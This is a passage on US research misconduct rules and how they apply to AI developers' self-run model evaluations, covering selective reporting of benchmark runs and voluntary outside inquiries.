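The US misconduct rules described earlier depend on who funds the research. Agencies other than the Public Health Service, such as the National Science Foundation, have rules for the research they support. A company that tests its own model with its own money and publishes the score on its website is normally outside all of these rules, even if it deletes results to improve the score.

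There are exceptions. University researchers and companies are covered when they evaluate AI models under a federal grant. Many universities also apply their misconduct policies to privately funded research, so an academic paid by a developer to run an evaluation may be subject to their university's policy.

Even where the rules apply, misconduct requires a significant departure from accepted practices. Wohnig and colleagues note that selective reporting often falls within current norms in AI, so a developer could argue that publishing only the best of five runs was normal. Clearer reporting standards would weaken that defense.

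A developer can still adopt the federal definitions voluntarily and promise an outside inquiry into any serious evidence of falsification. Bell Labs, also a private company, published the findings of its inquiry into Schön.
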